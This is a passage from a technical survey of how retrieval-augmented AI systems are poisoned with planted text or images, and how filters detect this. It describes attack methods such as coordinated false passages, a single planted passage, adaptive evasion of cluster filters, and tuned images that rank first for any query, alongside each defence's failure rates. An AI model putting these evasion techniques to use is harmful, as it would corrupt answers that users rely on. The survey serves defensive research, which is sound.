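This conflicts with the Mahalanobis result less directly than it may seem. Kim and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which clean data varies least. Reducing the earlier example to one dimension in the same way would keep only the rising diagonal, placing passage A 4.24 from the centre and passage B, the abnormal one, exactly at the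 centre. Two groups that overlap in a plot may therefore be easy to separate in the full space. The plot is better evidence against filters that use plain distance or closeness to the question.

Their alternative, gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP), examines individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many attacks insert tokens just to raise a passage's similarity to the question, and these often make little sense in context. GMTP checks each retrieved passage as follows:

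1. It calculates how strongly the similarity score responds to a small change in each token's vector.
2. It selects up to ten of the tokens with the strongest response.
3. It hides each of these tokens in turn and uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to estimate the probability of the original token.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
5. It removes the passage if this average is less than a tenth of the average for passages known to be relevant.

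On NQ with DPR, a widely used retriever, relevant passages averaged 0.225, which put the threshold at 0.0225. Poisoned passages from *PoisonedRAG* averaged about 0.0002. Kim and colleagues tested three attacks on three question sets with two retrievers, and GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved poisoned passages in every combination. They report a false positive rate between 2.3% and 5.1%.

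The same experiments included two simpler filters, based on vector length and perplexity. The vector-length filter again worked with Contriever, removing at least 95% of the poison, but it removed almost none in most tests with DPR. The perplexity filter caught nearly all the passages from the two attacks that produce garbled text. It was unreliable against the third attack, which uses a language model to choose fluent wording, with detection rates from 2% to 87%. GMTP can still detect such passages because it focuses on the few tokens that matter most for retrieval, whereas perplexity is averaged over the whole text.

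GMTP's false alarms noticeably reduce performance. With Contriever on MS MARCO and no attack, GMTP lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.515 to 0.386 and the share of correct answers from 71% to 59.5%.

GMTP also depends on poisoned passages containing unnatural tokens. When Kim and colleagues limited the *PoisonedRAG* attack to optimising one token per passage, GMTP removed between 50% and 70% of the retrieved poison. They did not test false passages written entirely in natural language. They argue that an attacker who doesn't optimise the text can't be sure that the system will retrieve it. However, Xian and colleagues studied an attack that copies the question without optimising any text, and it reached the top two results more than half the time in every setting. The copied question is ordinary language, so GMTP may miss it, but the Mahalanobis filter detects this kind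 of passage.

### Passages that are too alike

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question so that the false answer appears to have more than one source. This defeats a filter that looks for isolated items, as in the earlier example with photographs of mugs. A cluster filter treats the closeness of the planted items as a sign of poisoning.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means to split the passages retrieved for each question into two clusters and treats a very tight cluster as suspicious. The filter also checks how much wording the passages in a cluster share, since poisoned passages for the same question tend to repeat one another's phrases. This check is meant to avoid removing a cluster that contains one poisoned passage and several clean ones. In a second stage, the language model generates information about the question from its training, compares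 this with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict with it.

With five retrieved passages per question on NQ, the first stage detected poison well when the attacker had planted at least two. Its F1 score was between 89.5% and 98.1% with one common embedding model. When there was no poison, it still removed 12% of the clean passages on NQ and 33% on MS MARCO.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly poisoned passages cluster. They ran three attacks on 100 questions from each of the three question sets, for 900 cases in total. In 896 cases, the poisoned passages were closer on average to one another than to the benign ones. In 862, the clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned passages in a single cluster. All four exceptions to the first result and 18 of the 38 exceptions to the second came from MS MARCO, under an attack that rewords each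 passage to suit the retriever. The tight clustering is unsurprising because the five passages planted for each question all assert the same false answer.

In one example, the question is what an international football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper, but the answer in five planted passages is the world's best defender. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five, drops near-copies, and finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour. These distances are between 0.319 and 0.362 for the planted passages and between 0.611 and 0.951 for the other five. The largest gap in the sorted list is between 0.362 and 0.611, so GuardRAG uses the midpoint, 0.486, as its threshold. It merges passages into clusters as long as the average distance between them is below this threshold. The five planted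 passages form one cluster, and each of the others stays alone.

GuardRAG then scores every cluster that has at least three members:

score = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, and spread is the average distance of the members from that centre. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score. In this example, the passage with the right answer remains, and the model answers correctly.

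In tests of GuardRAG with five planted passages per question, the average attack success rate over six language models was between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the attack and question set. GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned passages retrieved and at most 10% of the benign ones. Without a defence, Llama-2-13B, one of the six models, gave the attacker's answer to 77% to 87% of the questions under the simplest attack.

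Honest sources can be as similar to one another as planted ones. Jiao and colleagues describe a question about which county the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County and four benign ones correctly named Lehigh County, but all nine were short descriptions of the same place. The threshold was 0.697, and GuardRAG merged all nine passages into one cluster and removed it, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, but no longer had any evidence for the answer. In a separate test without poison, they added paraphrases of correct passages to the retrieved set. GuardRAG removed 36% of the benign passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% without the paraphrases.

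*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027; released October 2026) gives the clearest comparison of isolation and clustering. The researchers planted three poisoned passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages in total. A filter that removed isolated passages eliminated all the retrieved poison in 17% of attacks, while their own filter, CoordGuard, did so in 73%. CoordGuard links two passages when they are similar to each other, both are relevant to the question, and the link is unusually strong compared with those between other retrieved pairs. It then removes the linked group that scores highest on similarity, relevance and size.

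On NQ, CoordGuard reduced the ASR from 57.6% to 16.7% among questions for which the system retrieved at least one planted passage. It also reduced accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%, because it removed a group of passages for about 90% of ordinary questions. Li and colleagues examined the questions that the system got wrong because of CoordGuard and found that, for 80% of them, it had removed every supporting passage.

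An operator can instead let CoordGuard act only when a group's score is unusually high for clean retrievals. With a threshold that about 10% of clean questions exceeded, the filter acted on 51% of the attacked ones. This version kept accuracy at 30.8%, but the ASR was 32.5%. If one question in a thousand were attacked, only about 0.5% of the filter's interventions would be on attacked questions.

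Removing poisoned passages also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Of the questions that the attack had hijacked in the undefended system, the filtered system answered 21% correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 12%, and gave some other answer to 61%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40%. For this experiment, Li and colleagues had made sure the lower-ranked passages were clean, which an operator can't assume.

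### One planted passage

Cluster filters are weak against a single planted passage, because one passage can't form a cluster. When Zhou and colleagues planted one passage among the five retrieved, the F1 score of the clustering stage on NQ fell to 3.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model and only this stage active, the ASR was 50% with one planted passage and 2% with two. An attacker who expects this filter would therefore do better to plant one passage rather than two. The attacker would lose little by doing so, since one passage achieved an ASR of 73% in the undefended system and two achieved 93%.

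The low detection rate is partly deliberate. Without the check on shared wording, k-means still splits the five passages into two clusters, and the filter removes the tighter one. Removing the check raised the F1 score for a single planted passage to 27.5%, but the filter then discarded almost half the clean passages. Zhou and colleagues preferred to keep the clean passages and leave a lone poisoned one to the second stage, in which the language model uses its internal knowledge. With both stages active, the attack success rate was 9%.

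The second stage's effectiveness depends on what the model knows. The Llama model in that test answered 70% of the NQ questions correctly without retrieval. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three planted passages and a model that could answer only 15.5% of their questions by itself. The second stage lowered the ASR only from 31% to 27%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 30% to 22%. A system that retrieves text because its model lacks the information can't rely on that model to recognise false text.

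GuardRAG ignores clusters with fewer than three members, so it can remove one or two planted passages only if they cluster with benign ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the system retrieves only a few poisoned passages. Their main experiments used three or five.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of planted passages by keeping the question and the clean evidence the same.

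| Planted passages among five | ASR without a defence | ASR with CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The filter works best when there are at least two planted passages to link. It also more than halves the attack success rate for a single planted passage, but the reason is less clear because, according to Li and colleagues, a single passage joins no group. The filter may sometimes link the planted passage to clean passages on the same subject and remove them together.

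### When the planted passages outnumber the clean ones

A lone planted passage may still be detectable because it disagrees with the other retrieved passages. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this disagreement in an encoder's internal state. The filter encodes the question alone, encodes it again with each retrieved passage, and takes the difference as the passage's effect. It then subtracts the average effect of all the passages, which removes most of what they have in common, such as their subject. Quan and colleagues find that the remaining vectors of benign passages point in roughly the same direction, while those of poisoned passages do not.

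The filter finds the common direction by calculating the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. In one dimension this is the ordinary median. Suppose three clean passages have the values 1, 2 and 3, and two poisoned ones have the value 100. The mean is 41.2, which is far from both groups, but the median is 3, so the filter would correctly treat the two poisoned passages as outliers. If the attacker also replaces the 3 with 100, the median becomes 100, and the filter removes the two remaining clean passages as outliers.

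This is why the method needs an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter then keeps half of the retrieved passages, none of them poisoned, provided that the benign passages agree closely and every poisoned passage is clearly separate from them. The theorem doesn't establish that false passages are always separate.

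These conditions are more demanding than the phrase "honest majority" suggests. Let k be the number of retrieved passages, m the number of poisoned ones, and Δ the largest distance between any two benign vectors. After the filter has subtracted the average, let c be the centre of the benign vectors and p the centre of the poisoned ones. One condition of the theorem is

‖c‖ > Δ · k / (k − 2m)

Because the filter has subtracted the average, all the vectors sum to zero, so (k − m)c + mp = 0. It follows that the distance between the two centres is k/m times the length of c, and therefore

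‖c − p‖ > Δ · k² / (m(k − 2m))

With ten retrieved passages, the right-hand side is 12.5Δ for one or four poisoned passages and about 8.3Δ for two or three. So the theorem applies only if the centres of the two groups are at least eight times as far apart as the two most dissimilar benign passages. Retrieved passages are rarely that uniform, because some are usually only loosely related to the question. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to the filter's performance than the theorem.

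When one of ten passages was poisoned, the filter kept the attack success rate between 3% and 11% in all 27 combinations of attack, question set and language model, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. Cluster filters fail in this case. The filter did not affect ordinary accuracy on MS MARCO with Mistral-7B, but reduced it from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

Quan and colleagues then increased the number of poisoned passages. With two among ten, the ASR stayed below 14%. With four, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though most passages were still benign. With five, its accuracy on NQ was only 31%. The result with four is consistent with the theorem, whose conditions on agreement and separation may fail before benign passages lose their majority.

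A majority of clean passages may also not be enough because many retrieved passages don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% don't directly contain the correct answer. At that rate, only one or two of five clean passages would support the right answer, and two planted passages that agree could match or outnumber them.

Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, two defences that favour the answer the passages agree on. With one poisoned passage among the five retrieved, the attack success rate (ASR) was 22.8%. It rose to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three, which is about the same as with no defence. Another filter, SeCon-RAG, splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. Under a coordinated attack, the more consistent cluster is often the poisoned one, and the ASR was 40.7%.

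An attacker can supply most of the passages retrieved for a question while controlling only a tiny share of the whole store. Li and colleagues planted three passages per question, and all three were among the five retrieved for 52.9% of the questions. Those planted passages skipped the first stage of retrieval. When they had to pass through it, they formed a majority for 19.9% of the questions.

Filters that remove tight clusters don't need most of the retrieved passages to be clean. When all five retrieved passages were poisoned, the clustering stage of TrustRAG kept the attack success rate on NQ at 6% with Llama-3.1-8B. But such a filter is just as likely to remove a tight cluster of clean passages. RAGSentinel and SeCon-RAG, by contrast, tend to keep tight clusters of poisoned passages. Embeddings alone don't show whether close agreement makes passages more or less trustworthy, so the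 operator has to decide. Across the seven embedding models that Li and colleagues tried, CoordGuard's score separated attacked questions from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.657 to 0.740.

### Attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attacker could try to avoid a cluster filter by making the planted passages less alike. In one of two tests of this, Jiao and colleagues split the five poisoned passages into a group of three and a group of two with different content. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, and the attack success rate was 6%. Since GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, it could have removed at most three of the five passages, or 60%, if the two groups had formed separate clusters. The passages must therefore have been too similar in the embedding space to separate.

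The second attack used feedback from the filter. The attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and searched for the five that were least concentrated but still easy to retrieve. GuardRAG removed 72% of these, and the ASR rose from 6% in the first test to 23%, compared with 77% in the undefended system. The attacker achieved this increase only by selecting among existing passages.

Li and colleagues found smaller effects with CoordGuard. Selecting passages with a lower score raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 18% to 22%, and also checking whether the passages misled the language model raised it to 23%. Generating passages to be less coordinated raised it to 29%. Giving each passage a different argument for the same false answer strengthened the attack on the undefended system but not on the filtered one. Every passage still had to mention the subject of the question, which alone kept their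 embeddings close together. The gated version was more vulnerable. At a strict threshold, the attacker reduced the share of attacked questions on which the filter acted from 33% to 13%, and the ASR reached 50.5%.

Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted passages, and the attack success rate on Natural Questions stayed at 9% or below. They measured this with both stages of TrustRAG running, so the result doesn't show whether the clustering stage still worked or the language model's own knowledge made up for its failure.

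Quan and colleagues designed three attacks on RAGSentinel, each aimed at a different step of the filter. The attacks raised the ASR only slightly, for instance from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. However, the attacker knew the method but had no access to the encoder, so could not check how a candidate passage would score. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed that the filter used it could run it. Quan and colleagues leave attackers with encoder access as an open problem.

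None of these studies tested the Mahalanobis filter against an adaptive attack. To lower the filter's score for a poisoned passage, an attacker would probably have to reduce the passage's component along the question's embedding, which would also make it harder to retrieve. Measurements by Xian and colleagues suggest there is room to do this. With Contriever, a poisoned passage's retrieval score was about as high as that of the question itself, while the best clean passages reached only 15% to 28% of that value, so a poisoned passage could move much closer to the clean ones and still outrank them.

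## Consistency and abnormality checks on image-text pairs

A filter can check whether an entry's image and caption match. If they don't, someone may have tampered with one of them. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this check and a detector for abnormal text and images against four attacks. Both did about as well as random guessing, or worse.

### Targeted and global attacks

Ha and colleagues attacked a system that answers text questions from a store of captioned images. CLIP first ranks the entries by comparing the question with their images, not their captions. In some configurations, a VLM then reorders the top five, with or without their captions. A VLM answers from the top one or two entries. The researchers tested the attack on 125 questions from the MultimodalQA dataset and 1,261 from WebQA, all of which two VLMs had answered wrongly without retrieval.

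The targeted attack plants one false entry for each question. A language model generates a wrong answer and a caption that supports it, and an image generator creates a matching image. For a question about how many characters are in the painting *Twelfth Night*, the correct answer is three, but the planted caption describes a painting of that name with five. The basic version requires no access to the system. In the tuned version, the attacker knows the retriever and makes tiny changes to the image that bring its embedding closer to the question's. Without reranking, the basic entries ranked first for 36.0% of the MultimodalQA questions, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 22.4%. Tuning raised these figures to 88.8% and 56.8%.

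The global attack uses the same few entries to spoil the answers to every question. Its image starts as random noise and is unrelated to the questions, but its embedding is close to those of all the questions. The attacker writes a caption saying that the image is relevant. In one version, the attacker knows only the retriever and plants five entries. The system then retrieved the right image for 1.6% of the MultimodalQA questions, down from 83.2%. In the other version, the attacker also knows the VLMs and plants a single entry that makes the system output an apology instead of an answer.

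### Why a false caption can pass

The consistency check calculates the cosine similarity between an entry's image and its caption, and flags the entry if the value is below a threshold. Developers first used it to clean training data, for example by using CLIP to filter web material for LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) applied the check to poisoned training data. Their attacker planted 125 pairs that joined captions about sheep to photographs of aeroplanes, so that image searches for sheep would return aeroplanes. Clean pairs had a similarity of around 0.25 and poisoned ones around 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.20. When they trained the model on unfiltered data, 93.6% of test captions about sheep returned an aeroplane in the first ten results. Filtering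 reduced this to 1.6%, and ordinary searches worked about as well as before. They don't report how many clean pairs the filter removed.

Yang, He and colleagues attribute this success to the mismatch their attack creates. A model can learn to associate sheep with aeroplanes only from pairs that combine the two. An attacker who poisons a knowledge base does not need such pairs, because no model trains on the entries. The false picture of *Twelfth Night* matches its false caption, and the check compares them only with each other.

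A consistency check on this store would mostly catch entries that do no harm. When Ha and colleagues attached the false captions to blank or irrelevant images, the system never retrieved the entries. With the correct images, it retrieved them for 28% to 43% of questions but gave the attacker's answer to only 5% to 7%, about as often as with blank images.

For the main test, Ha and colleagues used more than 50,000 clean entries to set the threshold at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The check detected none of the poison in any of the four attacks, which is worse than guessing. If the 125 basic targeted entries had followed the same distribution as clean ones, about six would be expected to fall below the threshold, and the probability of none doing so is about 0.2% (0.95¹²⁵). The planted captions apparently fit their images better than honest captions do. This is plausible because an honest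 caption may give names and dates that the picture doesn't show, while an image generator draws what the caption describes.

An operator could instead flag captions that match their images suspiciously well. The published result doesn't show whether this would work. Reversing the rule would catch all the poisoned entries, but it would also flag 95% of the clean ones. An attacker could probably avoid a stricter version by writing a caption that matches the image less closely.

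The global entries pass for another reason. Ha and colleagues explain that tuning moves the image towards the region where CLIP places text, which makes it similar to most sentences, including its own caption. This similarity depends on the encoder, and the image's embedding shifted substantially when they switched from CLIP to the related encoder OpenCLIP. A consistency check that used a different encoder from the retriever might therefore expose the mismatch between the noise and its caption. It would not help with the targeted entries, because their images do depict what their captions describe.

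### What the detection rates count

The other detector flags an item if its text has high perplexity or if feature squeezing finds signs of tampering in its image. Feature squeezing tests whether a prediction changes when the image loses fine detail. Ha and colleagues again set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 5% on clean MultimodalQA data.

| Attack | Planted entries | Consistency check | Perplexity or feature squeezing |
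|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, basic | 1 per question | 0% | 10.4% |
| Targeted, tuned | 1 per question | 0% | 7.2% |
| Global, retriever known | 5 in total | 0% | 3.2% |
| Global, all models known | 1 in total | 0% | 4.0% |

The last two rates are below the FPR, so the detector flagged the global attacks less often than clean data. It flagged 9 of 125 items in the tuned targeted attack, and a filter that flagged 5% of items at random would flag at least that many about one time in six. Only the result for the basic attack, 13 of 125 (10.4%), is clearly better than chance, and even then the detector missed about 90% of the poisoned items.

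The figures for the global attacks seem to be shares of the test's 125 questions, since all four rates in the last column are multiples of 1/125. They can't be shares of planted entries, because the rate would have to be 0% or 100% with one entry and a multiple of 20% with five. The verdict on the same entry would then have varied from one question to the next, which could happen if the detector examined the system's answers. In a separate test of perplexity alone, Ha and colleagues did measure the model's output, not the stored captions.

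A filter on incoming entries has one chance to catch a global entry, while a detector that runs on each question has many. Suppose the detector has an independent 4% chance of flagging the global entry on each question, and the operator deletes any entry at its first flag. The global entry then has less than a 2% chance of surviving 100 questions. But the operator would tend to delete a clean entry even sooner if the system retrieved it as often and the detector flagged it 5% of the time.

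Neither component reliably separated poisoned from clean data when tested alone. Ha and colleagues first set each threshold at the highest score among clean examples, which flagged no clean data but no poisoned data either. When they lowered the thresholds to the average clean score, the perplexity filter flagged 31% to 33% of clean examples and 24% to 33% of poisoned ones, while feature squeezing flagged 44% to 46% of clean examples and 40% to 51% of poisoned ones. The basic targeted attack has nothing for either measure to detect, because its captions are fluent and its images contain no hidden changes. The perplexity filter had its lowest detection rates on the attack that makes the system apologise, probably because a short apology is very predictable text.

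### The untested claim about outliers

Ha and colleagues also conclude that simple outlier detection on embeddings is ineffective against these attacks. They cite activation clustering and STRIP but did not run either, or any other outlier filter on embeddings. Their evidence is a plot made with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep close neighbours together when showing high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. Because t-SNE distorts the distances between groups, overlap in the plot is weak evidence that outlier detection fails, as it was for poisoned text passages.

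For the global attack, the plot even suggests the opposite. It shows the images and the questions in separate clusters, and the attack moves an image out of the image cluster towards the questions. An outlier filter should find an image that is far from all the others.

CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, but images still occupy one region of the embedding space and texts another. This separation is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports gaps of 0.34 to 0.36 for CLIP models trained with embeddings of 64 to 512 dimensions.

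Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trace the gap to CLIP's training objective. The objective requires each image to be more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A parameter called the temperature, τ, controls how heavily it penalises mistakes. Let a be the similarity to the correct caption and m the highest similarity to any caption. At a low temperature, the penalty is approximately

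(m − a) / τ

If a is 0.30, m is 0.34 and τ is 0.01, the penalty is 4. The model can reduce it by learning to rank the correct caption first, or by pulling all the similarities halfway towards their average, which halves the penalty to 2 without correcting the ranking. If training continues in this second direction, the captions end up in a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

Mager and colleagues tested this explanation with two encoders that both processed handwritten digits and started with identical weights. The two sets of embeddings still separated completely at a low temperature, so the gap doesn't require a difference between images and text. They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A linear classifier, which divides the space with a single flat boundary, could then tell image embeddings and text embeddings apart with 99.98% accuracy.

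### Misplaced and excessively similar images

An operator could use such a classifier to flag stored images that lie on the text side of the boundary. Neither Ha and colleagues nor Mager and colleagues tested this on planted images, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured a very similar attack, in which one altered image ranks highly for almost any query. We can use their results to estimate how far such an image moves.

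With ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of data including images and text, the average similarity was 0.014 between a random image and the texts, and 0.311 between an image and its correct caption. The planted image had an average similarity of 0.392 to the queries, so it was closer to a typical query than the correct image was.

Let t be the average of all the query embeddings, each of length one. An image's average similarity to the queries is then

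‖t‖ · cos(image, t)

Zhang and colleagues report that the queries have an average cosine similarity of 0.454 to t, which is also the length of t. Dividing by this length gives a cosine of about 0.03 between a random image and t, compared with 0.86 for the planted image. By this measure, the planted image is closer to t than most texts are.

The attacker cannot reduce this value much. To outrank correct images for most queries, the planted image needs an average similarity of roughly 0.31, and so a cosine of at least 0.68 with t. A test for misplaced images should therefore have a good chance of detecting the global attack. If the classifier's 99.98% accuracy carried over to clean images in a store of 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 20 of them. The real number could be higher, since a scanned page or a screenshot may lie closer to text than a photograph does. The test also depends on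 the gap. When Mager and colleagues changed the training objective, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, while retrieval remained almost as good.

A test for excessive similarity doesn't rely on the gap. Zhang and colleagues ran 25,000 captions as queries against 5,000 COCO images. The planted image ranked first for 21,136 of them, and no clean image ranked first for more than 102. An operator who ran 1,000 typical queries and recorded the top result for each would see the planted image about 850 times and the most frequent clean image about four times.

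Zhang and colleagues did not test this count as a filter, but they tested querybank normalisation, which lowers the scores of images that closely resemble many typical queries. The method cut the share of queries for which the planted image ranked first from 85.1% to 0%, and it slightly improved retrieval when there was no attack. The operator has to repeat the calculation whenever the store changes. A faster variant still left the planted image in the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

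Narrower attacks were harder to stop. Images aimed at a group of related queries ranked first for all of those queries without the correction and for 95.3% with it. They also ranked first for an average of 8.6% of unrelated queries, so counting how often each image ranks first might still expose many of them. Images aimed at queries containing a particular word were less effective, ranking first for 28.6% of those queries. But they ranked first for only 0.2% of unrelated queries, a smaller share than for the clean image that ranked first most often.

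The targeted attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* is even narrower, because each image has to be retrieved for only one question. Ha and colleagues report that poisoned images were 31.2% more similar to the question than the true images on MultimodalQA, and 40.7% more similar on WebQA. They discuss these figures alongside the tuned attack. Whether a similarity threshold could detect the poisoned images depends on how much the scores of clean images vary, which they don't report.

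Suppose clean images have an average similarity of 0.25 to the question, which would put the average for poisoned images at 0.328, and both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean images would catch about 99% of poisoned ones if the standard deviation were 0.02, but only about 36% if it were 0.06. The filter could run only after a question arrived.

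An attacker could also stop tuning as soon as the image outranks the true one, which would remove most of the excess similarity. The basic targeted images need no tuning. They ranked first for only 36.0% of the questions, so there is little reason to expect their similarity to be excessive, and no reason to expect them to fall outside the region where other images lie.

### Seven filters on medical images

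*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of filters on an image-text store. It covers systems that take a patient's image, fetch similar images with their reports, and use these to answer a question. The attacker doesn't know the questions but has a sample of images like those in the store. The attacker plants 40 entries, less than 1% of the total. Each pairs an image that closely resembles a common type in the store with a report that contains subtle errors, such as describing a normal heart as mildly enlarged.

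They tested seven filters on a collection of chest X-rays, using CLIP as the retriever. The table gives the share of queries with at least one poisoned entry in the top one, three or five results.

| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
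| Perplexity | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Anomaly detection among the results | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| Removal of very high similarity scores | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Removal of low similarity scores | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

Yang, Zheng and colleagues describe their attack as robust to all these filters, which fairly summarizes most rows. The clustering filters remove isolated items and unusually dense groups, but the planted images lie near the centres of ordinary groups. Text clustering slightly increased the rate for the top result, presumably by removing clean entries that would have outranked poisoned ones.

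The consistency check did noticeably better than in *MM-PoisonRAG*, lowering the rate for the top five by 18 percentage points. This is probably because the attack alters the image and the report for different purposes. It changes the image to bring it closer to other X-rays, without regard to the image's own report, so the two may no longer match. An attacker who expected the check could try to keep them consistent.

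Removing very high scores had the largest effect on the top result, but a poisoned entry still ranked first for a quarter of the queries. A test for misplaced images would probably not help here, because the system compares images with images and the attacker has no reason to move an image towards the text. Zhang and colleagues found that their universal images were also much less effective in this setting. With ImageBind, a planted image ranked first for 5.5% of image queries, compared with 85.1% of text queries.

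These results aren't directly comparable with the detection rates in *MM-PoisonRAG*. Yang, Zheng and colleagues give no false positive rate, so the consistency check may have discarded many good reports. They also count affected queries rather than detected entries, so their rate doesn't change if a filter removes one poisoned entry and another takes its place in the top five.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues also asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned reports among 200 texts. The average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes are hard to notice, but the lower share of poisoned texts alone could explain much of the decline. For example, readers who caught 55% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 8% of the clean ones would score 0.49 with 20 poisoned texts and 0.12 with two. Such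 readers would far outperform the abnormality detector in *MM-PoisonRAG*.

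## A watermark designed to pass as an ordinary image

Unlike the planted images described so far, a watermark image doesn't need a false claim or an alteration meant to attract a retriever. The data owner who plants it wants it to produce an answer that no other image in the collection would, and can make it look ordinary in every other respect. In *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment*, Chen, Lou and Wang (2025) built a watermark of this kind, called AQUA, and tested whether a VLM could filter it out. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

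### The unauthorised user runs the filter

AQUA is for platforms where several data owners contribute images to a shared knowledge base and other companies build RAG services on it. If a company uses a collection without permission, the owner can't inspect the company's store and can only query its public service and read the answers. The unauthorised company is therefore the one with a reason to filter, because it wants to delete the watermarks before the owner asks about them.

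The results are still relevant to security, because a filter works the same way regardless of why an image was planted. The unauthorised user and a security team both have a store of mostly normal images with a few planted ones, and neither knows which are planted. Both also lose something when they delete normal images. A company that took a collection to improve its service, for example, gains little if it has to delete half of it.

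A watermark image is easier to hide than a poisoned one. A poisoner has to target questions that users actually ask, so the poisoned image competes with legitimate images for the same questions. A watermark's owner also writes the question, and can ask about something that no other image shows. The watermark therefore needs no tuning to rank first, and a filter that misses it might still catch some poisoned images. The closest counterpart in security is a planted entry that stays dormant until a query contains its trigger. However, Chen and colleagues told their filter what kind of watermark to look for, and a security team usually doesn't know that much about an attack.

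### An invented acronym and an improbable scene

The first design relies on the VLM's ability to read. The owner invents an acronym and a full name for it, such as UGP for Unicorn Grammar Parser, and makes an image that contains both. The text can be black on a white background, or it can appear on a shop front, street sign or book cover. The probe query starts with a sentence such as "Background: UGP is a machine", which helps the retriever find the image, and then asks for the full name of UGP. A VLM that receives the image can read the name from it, but would otherwise have almost no chance of guessing it because the owner made it up.

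The second design is for VLMs that are poor at reading text in images. The owner describes an improbable scene, such as a dog reading a book with a red apple on its head, and uses an image generator to draw it. The probe query mentions the reading dog and asks what fruit is on its head. To choose a scene, Chen and colleagues suggest first combining objects that rarely occur together, which makes the image easy to retrieve. The owner then discards any description that a language model scores as too improbable, which keeps the scene fairly natural. The rare combination probably also makes the image easier for a filter to find, but discarding the most improbable descriptions reduces this effect.

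The researchers used 50 watermark images, with ten probe queries for each, and searched the 58,075 images of MultimodalQA and the 389,749 of WebQA. CLIP returned five images per query. The acronym watermarks nearly always came first, with an average rank of 1.03 in MultimodalQA and 1.05 in WebQA. The spatial watermarks averaged 1.29 and 1.85. When the retriever found the watermark, the four VLMs tested gave the expected answer in 75% to 99.6% of cases for acronym watermarks and 68% to 98% for spatial ones.

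With one watermark in the store, none of more than 10,000 ordinary questions from the two datasets retrieved it. But a user who doesn't know about a watermark could still retrieve it by asking a question that resembles its probe. For example, one watermark shows a monkey holding a banana like a telephone, and its probe asks what fruit the monkey is holding. Less precise versions of such probes, such as "What is the monkey holding?", retrieved their watermarks at an average rank of 2.9 in MultimodalQA.

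### How the owner tests a suspect service

The owner sends the probe queries to the suspect service and gives each answer a score of 1 if it contains the expected words and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the verification success rate. The owner then compares this rate with that of a system known not to contain the watermarks, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of scores to have different variances:

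t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two success rates, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of queries. The further t is from 0, the less likely the difference is due to chance alone.

In practice, the owner can't observe the suspect service both with and without the watermarks. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that owners run the probe queries on their own system, once with the watermarked collection and once with the unwatermarked one, and use the results as a reference. They give cautious example values as a starting point.

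| Design | Success rate without watermarks | Variance | Success rate with watermarks | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Spatial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

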